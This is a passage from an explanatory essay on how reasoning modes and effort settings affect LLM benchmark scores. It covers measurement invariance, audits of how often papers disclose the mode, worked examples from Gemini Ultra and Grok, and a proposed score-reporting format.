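*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examined the questions individually. Its "digital twins" are language models that receive information about a person and answer as that person would. In one condition with detailed information, 29 of 44 personality questions had different loadings in the twins and in people. This violates metric invariance, a weaker requirement that *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes as equal loadings with other parameters free to differ. A benchmark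 whose questions kept their discrimination across modes but not their difficulty would meet this requirement, but its scores still couldn't be compared directly across modes.

People and language models differ far more than two modes of the same model do, so these failures don't make a failure between modes likely.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Invariance concerns the questions inside a test, but testers also look at how a test's scores relate to other scores. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of different things. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) treats both as hypotheses to test on language models' responses, rather than assuming they carry over from human tests.

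A tester could give each model a mathematics test and a recall test, each in both direct and reasoning modes. If the modes measure the same abilities, direct mathematics scores should correlate more strongly with reasoned mathematics scores than with reasoned recall scores. If reasoned mathematics scores correlate most strongly with reasoned recall scores, the reasoning mode itself may be affecting both, for example because some models tend to run out of tokens.

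Model size complicates these comparisons, because large models tend to do better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when researchers use standard methods to extract a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, the main "ability" is often a stand-in for size. Suppose direct and reasoned mathematics scores correlate at 0.90, and their correlations with size are 0.90 and 0.95. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

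(0.90 − 0.90 × 0.95) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.95²)) ≈ 0.33.

Most of the apparent agreement between the modes would then come from model size. Hybrid models have the same size in both modes, so a high correlation between their scores in the two modes is weak evidence that the modes measure the same ability.

Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On results from a large public leaderboard, it fitted the data better than the standard factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a model based on scaling laws. A study of modes could use the same structure, with separate scores for each mode.

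### The nearest thing to a direct test

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, tested whether questions work differently for older and newer models by comparing models released before and after o1-preview appeared in September 2024. Their data covered 66 models and 1,055 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, each labelled by people as easy, medium or hard.

The researchers estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. They then tested whether newer models did better on hard problems than that ability predicted:

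logit P = αθ + c + δ × (1 if the model is newer, 0 if not).

Here c is the easiness of each problem, α is the discrimination of hard problems, and δ is the differential item functioning (DIF). The estimate of δ was about 0.40 logits, enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from 18% to 25%.

This isn't an effect of reasoning mode, because the newer models also differ in size, data and training. Of the 66 models, 52 were newer but only 32 had trained reasoning, and Meng and colleagues say that they can't isolate reasoning training as the cause. The estimate of 0.40 also assumes that hard problems discriminate no more sharply than the others. Meng and colleagues fixed α because estimating it together with δ gave unstable results, and δ could change sign with the starting values of the calculation. These real data have the same ambiguity as the invented example, because if hard problems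 discriminate more sharply, ability explains more of the newer models' lead and δ shrinks.

*CurveShift* also shows that raw gains can easily mislead. On a separate set of agent tasks, recent gains appeared to have shifted towards harder tasks. A Rasch model with a single rising ability reproduced most of that pattern, because newer models had little room to improve on the easy tasks.

Some studies compare the same models in both modes but don't test invariance. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) ran five models in both modes and found that they agreed with each other about equally in each (0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Moral judgments have no answer key, so the study couldn't estimate an ability from them. With thinking on, average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so it is doubtful that "thinking on" is a single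 condition. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) ran hybrid models from the Qwen3, EXAONE 4.0 and Claude families in both modes on Korean professional licensing exams and compared their scores by licence. Results like these would suit an invariance test if they covered more models and included each model's answer to every question.

### The data a direct test would need

A direct test would need question-level answers from many hybrid models, each run in both modes on the same questions. The tester would also have to confirm that the "off" runs were direct and that few replies hit the output limit, since long questions could otherwise show DIF only because the model ran out of tokens.

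The number of models sets a limit on what the test can detect. Suppose N models of similar ability answer a question once in each mode, with a chance p of success. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference in logits is about

√(2 / (N × p × (1 − p))).

With 50 models and a 50% chance of a correct answer, the standard error of a question's shift in difficulty between modes is 0.40 logits, so the shift would have to be about 0.8 logits to be detected. Detecting a shift of 0.40 logits on a single question would take about 190 models. Running the same models in both modes should reduce the error somewhat, but models that share an ancestor add less information than independent ones. Zheng and Yang also cite evidence that standard item response methods can be unreliable with few models.

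Testing groups of questions is more realistic than testing single questions. Pooling 50 similar questions could reduce the standard error from 0.40 to about 0.06 if the answers were independent. Meng and colleagues estimated one shift for all 350 hard problems. The tester would have to define the groups beforehand, for example as single-fact recall and multi-step calculation, because anyone who searches hundreds of questions afterwards will find some that seem to have changed. If only the calculation questions shifted, the recall questions could still serve as anchors that put both modes on one scale, and the tester could report calculation separately for each mode.

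## How published results report the mode and compare across it

Someone who has only a published score can't run any of these tests, and often can't find out whether the model was reasoning. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how often researchers report this when they apply language models to fields such as medicine, law and education.

### How often papers state the mode

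The study searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". The search returned 112,303 records. A paper qualified if it tested at least one named language model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract, decided whether the paper qualified and recorded its details. It kept 18,574 papers.

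For each paper whose main model could reason, the researchers checked whether the text disclosed if reasoning was on. When a paper tested several models, they counted the most capable one as the main model.

| Text searched | Papers on reasoning-capable models | Papers that state the mode | Share, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1,044 | 23 | 2.2% (1.3% to 3.6%) |
| Full text | 524 | 111 | 21.2% (17.9% to 24.9%) |

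The two rows cover different sets of papers. Gringras and Salahshoor could get machine-readable full text for only 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the total. The abstract row also excludes papers whose main model was GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the full-text row includes. Under a broader rule about which models count, the share of abstracts was still 2.2% (27 of 1,224).

The figure for full texts is more worrying, because a methods section exists to describe settings, while an abstract has little room for them. Gringras and Salahshoor emphasize abstracts because many readers go no further, and they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at diagnosis" may not learn that the model tested was small and had its reasoning off.

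The 21.2% includes even papers that report only that reasoning was on, without giving the effort level. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model, including tools and prompting strategy. That share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from 2026.

### How far to trust the audit

The audit relies on a language model to read thousands of papers, and the model makes errors. Two people independently coded a sample by hand to check the more subjective judgments. The model identified about 75% of the abstracts that the human coding classified as drawing a conclusion about AI in general, and it correctly excluded about 95% of the others.

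Whether a paper states its reasoning mode should be easier to judge, but the language model must first identify the paper's main model correctly to determine whether the question applies. In a check on 150 papers, three language models from different companies agreed on the main model about 85% of the time under the audit's rule. Before the researchers applied that rule, agreement was 79.2%, just under the 80% below which they had planned to stop, but they continued and reported the shortfall.

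Errors of this size probably don't change the conclusion. If the language model had missed half of all statements about reasoning mode and never reported one that wasn't there, the true rates would be 4.4% and 42.4%, and most papers would still leave the mode out.

It is less clear how far the rates apply to other papers. The keyword search found an estimated 60% of the relevant papers in two large OpenAlex topics. Medicine accounts for 50.4% of the papers with full text but 28.4% of the rest. The audit covers only research papers, so it doesn't show how often AI companies disclose the mode when they announce a model.

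Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, did a much smaller audit by hand. They began it after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. The two scores came from different scaffolds, the programs that let a model act as an agent.

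A single auditor then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers. Only two fully disclosed their inference settings, such as the sampling method and how many attempts went into each answer, and none of the eight papers on agents disclosed what the runs cost. Several predate trained reasoning, and twelve are too few to estimate a general rate. But the results suggest that automated coding alone doesn't explain the gaps in the larger audit.

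### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

A report can also state its settings and still compare scores across them. In December 2023, Google's Gemini Team announced in *Gemini* (2023) that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU, compared with a previous best of 86.4%. The previous best was GPT-4's. A table in the same report gives both models' scores under both procedures:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead in points |
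|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Chain of thought with 32 samples | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |
| The comparison in the text | 90.04% | 86.4% | +3.64 |

Ultra trails under one procedure and leads under the other. The lead in the text combines the change of procedure with the difference between the models:

90.04 − 86.4 = (90.04 − 83.7) + (83.7 − 86.4) = 6.34 − 2.7 = 3.64.

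The Gemini Team also described Ultra as the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU, which the benchmark's creators put at 89.8%. Ultra beat that figure by 0.24 points with 32 samples but fell 6.1 points short with the five-example prompt, so the claim holds only for the 32-sample procedure. Ultra still had the highest score of any model in the table.

The 6.34 points aren't the effect of chain of thought alone, because the sampling also changed. Ultra generated 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, their shared answer counted. Otherwise, the procedure used the model's single most likely answer without a chain of thought, so the score mixes two reasoning modes.

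An appendix reports that Ultra scored 84.0% with one direct answer, 85.0% with a vote over 32 chains of thought, and 90.0% once the rule for falling back on the direct answer was added. The chains and the vote added only one point, and the fallback rule added five. When the chains disagreed, the direct answer was evidently right more often than the vote. If the chains disagreed on a fifth of the questions, for example, direct answers would have to be 25 points more accurate than the vote on those questions to raise the total by five.

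The report's introduction makes a similar comparison on MMMU, a test with questions about images. It gives Ultra 62.4%, more than five points above the previous best. Ultra's score came from a majority vote over 32 attempts, while the previous best, 56.8%, came from a single attempt by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. When both models had one attempt, Ultra scored 59.4% and led by 2.6 points.

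### Grok 4.7 against Grok 4.6

Comparing two versions of the same model can raise the same problem. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and runs many models at more than one effort level. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* covers the models of the company that makes Grok, and Artificial Analysis lists the older Grok 4.6 separately, apparently on the same version of the index:

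| Configuration | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 31 | 12.4 |
| Grok 4.7, low | 31 | 10.3 |
| Grok 4.7, high | 35 | 20.5 |

At high effort, Grok 4.7 scores four points higher than the older model but takes 65% longer. At low effort, it ties with the older model and takes 17% less time. "Grok 4.7 scores higher" and "Grok 4.7 does as well in less time" are both fair descriptions, but the first describes the high-effort result and the second the low-effort result. The scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the tied scores could differ by almost a point.

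Grok 4.7 also scores 35 at xhigh, so it leads Grok 4.6 by four points when both have the same label. The two can't be compared at low or high effort on this version of the index, because Artificial Analysis gives no current score for Grok 4.6 at those levels.

In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2*, which used an earlier version of the index (4.3.2), Grok 4.6 scored 35 at low effort, 43 at medium and 44 at both high and xhigh. The nine-point difference between low and high effort is larger than the five-point gain over Grok 4.5 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when the model launched in August. The launch figures used a different version of the index, so the two differences aren't strictly comparable.

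The index version matters even more than the effort level here. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Grok 4.6* gives Grok 4.6 a score of 61 at high effort on version 4.1.1, but the same configuration scored 44 on version 4.3.2. The 31 in the table probably comes from version 5.0, whose weights Raschka uses in his gallery of models. Someone who compared Grok 4.6's 44 from an older page with Grok 4.7's 35 would conclude that Grok 4.7 was nine points worse.

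### What each reporting policy supports

Most published comparisons use one of a few policies to choose the reasoning setting. Two hypothetical models, C and D, illustrate how much this choice can matter. C defaults to medium effort and D to high.

| Effort level | C's score | C's tokens per question | D's score | D's tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 1,000 | 64% | 2,000 |
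| Medium | 70% | 2,000 | 72% | 4,000 |
| High | 74% | 4,000 | 80% | 16,000 |

At vendor defaults, D leads 80% to 70%. This is a reasonable basis for a claim about ordinary use, since many people never change the setting. But D uses eight times as many tokens, so much of its lead may come from its developer's choice of default.

When each model runs at its **highest setting**, D leads by six points. This policy suits claims about the upper limit of a model's ability, such as whether it can solve a kind of problem at all. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranks Grok 4.5 at high, Muse Spark 1.1 at xhigh and GPT-5.6 Sol at max in one list. That list can't show which model would lead at equal cost.

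A related policy is to use a model's best score at any setting. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, uses each model's best score on each benchmark. Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate ability. If a model's true score is the same at four settings, and each measurement has an independent random error of 2 points, the best of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. This favors models with several settings over models with only one.

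This also affects the *Frontier Lag* audit, which uses Epoch's index to measure how far the models in published papers trail the best available. A model tested with reasoning off still receives the index value based on its best settings, so the audit may understate how far behind such tests were.

**One score per setting.** This policy shows how changing the setting affects one model. Comparing two versions of a model at the same setting is also a natural way to study the effect of new training. D leads at every level, by 4, 2 and 6 points, but it uses two to four times as many tokens as C at each. A new version of a model can likewise gain by reasoning for longer at "medium" than the old one did.

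**Matched tokens or cost.** With tokens matched, C leads D by 70% to 64% at 2,000 tokens and by 74% to 72% at 4,000, even though it trailed at every named level. This supports a claim that C is more efficient within that range, but doesn't show how C would do with 16,000 tokens, where only D has a score. Matching by cost is more useful to a buyer, but a price cut can change the ranking even if neither model has changed.

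Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure efficiency as a ratio:

correct answers per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × accuracy ÷ average tokens per question.

On CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles, o4-mini got 76% right with an average of 6,232 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75% right with 14,416. That is 0.122 and 0.052 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, so o4-mini was about 2.3 times as efficient. Kaiser and colleagues also report how often each model ran out of tokens, which was the main reason Gemini was less efficient than o3.

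The ratio of correct answers to tokens can mislead if it is reported without accuracy. C gets 0.60 correct answers per 1,000 tokens at low effort and 0.185 at high effort, so a ranking by efficiency would favour low effort even though its accuracy is 14 points lower. Token counts also leave out energy use and response time, as Kaiser and colleagues note.

A **full curve**, which plots score against tokens or cost at every setting, lets readers make whichever of these comparisons they need. The developer Simon Willison describes a chart from Artificial Analysis in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, at max effort, scores 50 for about $0.028 per task. Several models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. A dotted "Pareto line" marks the results where no other model scores higher for the same money or less.

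Curves require the most runs, and the lines between their points imply scores at budgets that nobody tested. Willison's example also has a logarithmic cost axis, where 2 to 4 cents takes up as much space as $1.50 to $3. That makes it easy to overlook how much the last few points cost.

### Proposed rules

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI v1.2, for papers that test existing language models. Item 7 is the reasoning mode, and item 8 is the effort level or thinking budget. Other items cover the exact model version, test dates, tools, prompting, sampling and the number of runs.

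Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items: the model version, the reasoning mode where one exists, and the kind of capability the paper claims to measure (such as the best AI can do or what a cheaper model offers). They estimate that reporting these items would take about two sentences. But the checklist's separate specification bases rejection on the model version and the test date, so a paper could omit the reasoning mode and still go to review. They haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

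It seems a mistake to require item 7 but not item 8, because "reasoning on" would describe Grok 4.6 both at 35 and at 44. None of the 13 item titles mentions how many tokens the model used or how many replies hit the output limit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's list fills part of this gap by including input and output tokens, the dollar cost, and the rule for combining several attempts into one answer, which is needed to interpret Ultra's 90.04%.

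Nwadike and colleagues would have testers check the written steps as well as the answer. They also object to giving a model a fixed number of steps, since harder problems need more. A tight step budget can therefore change which problems a model can solve, which is a good reason to report the budget even when the claim is only about accuracy.

These are proposals, and there is little evidence yet that a checklist would change what researchers report. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical studies in leading journals. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version but only 15.1% gave details of the randomness in the model's answers. Researchers seem willing to report what is easy to look up, and the reasoning setting should be easy to look up if they record it during the test. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their own audit in 2028.

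### Objections

The most practical objection to testing several settings is cost. Disclosing one setting costs almost nothing, but by Mühlbacher's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, running 150 web research tasks at low effort as well as high effort would raise the bill by 44%, from $82.50 to $118.50.

A cheaper option is to run the second mode on a random sample of the questions. If the two modes give different results on a share s of n questions, and the net gain is small, the standard error of the gain is about

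√(s / n).

With s = 0.2 and n = 200, this is 3.2 points. A sample of this size would easily detect a gain like GPT-5.4's 12.74 points from reasoning, but would usually miss one like Claude Sonnet 4's 2.10. The tester should also state the sample size. Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider it rational to use a subset when a full agent benchmark costs thousands of dollars per model, and object only when authors don't disclose it.

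When a company hides a model's reasoning, outsiders can still report the model's accuracy and efficiency. Kaiser and colleagues' basic method needs only the correctness of each answer, the number of tokens and whether the reply was cut off, all of which are available for closed models. Outsiders can't check whether the hidden reasoning was valid, so a report on such a model should avoid claiming that it was.

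Reasoning can't be turned off in some models, so a rule that required a direct-answer score would exclude them. A report can instead mark that score as unavailable, as it would have to for GPT-6 Astra. It shouldn't put results from the lowest effort level in a column headed "no reasoning". If one model uses 300 reasoning tokens per question at its lowest setting and another uses none, comparing them is useful to someone who wants fast answers, but it doesn't show which is better at answering directly.

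### An adequate score report

Here is a report for the invented model C on an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions. It is meant to show people what to expect at the default setting.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy in ordinary use, at the developer's default effort |
| Model | C, version of 14 August 2026, through the developer's own service |
| Test dates | 1 to 3 September 2026 |
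| Benchmark | Version 2.1, all 1,000 questions; a program compares final answers with the key |
| Reasoning mode | Trained reasoning, effort set explicitly to "medium"; request log confirms the value sent |
| Prompt and tools | Question plus "Give only the final answer"; no solved examples, no tools |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together |
| Sampling | Developer's fixed temperature; one attempt per question; three complete runs |
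| Score | 70.0% on average (runs: 69.4%, 70.1%, 70.5%); 95% interval 67.2% to 72.8% |
| Tokens used | Average 2,000 per question, median 1,100; no reasoning tokens on 6% of replies |
| Unfinished replies | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%), counted as wrong; accuracy among finished replies 70.9% |
| Cost | $60 for 6 million output tokens at $10 per million |
| Other settings | Low: 60.0% with 1,000 tokens. High: 74.0% with 4,000 tokens. Same prompt, limit and number of runs |
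| Reasoning off | Not available for this model |
| Question-level results | Published for every run and setting |

The interval is wider than the spread between the three runs because it also accounts for the choice of questions. A different set of 1,000 similar questions could easily move the score by two points, no matter how many times the model answered the current set.

An abstract can use a shorter version: "At its default medium effort, model C (version of 14 August 2026) answered 70.0% of questions correctly in one attempt each, using an average of 2,000 tokens per question with a limit of 32,000."
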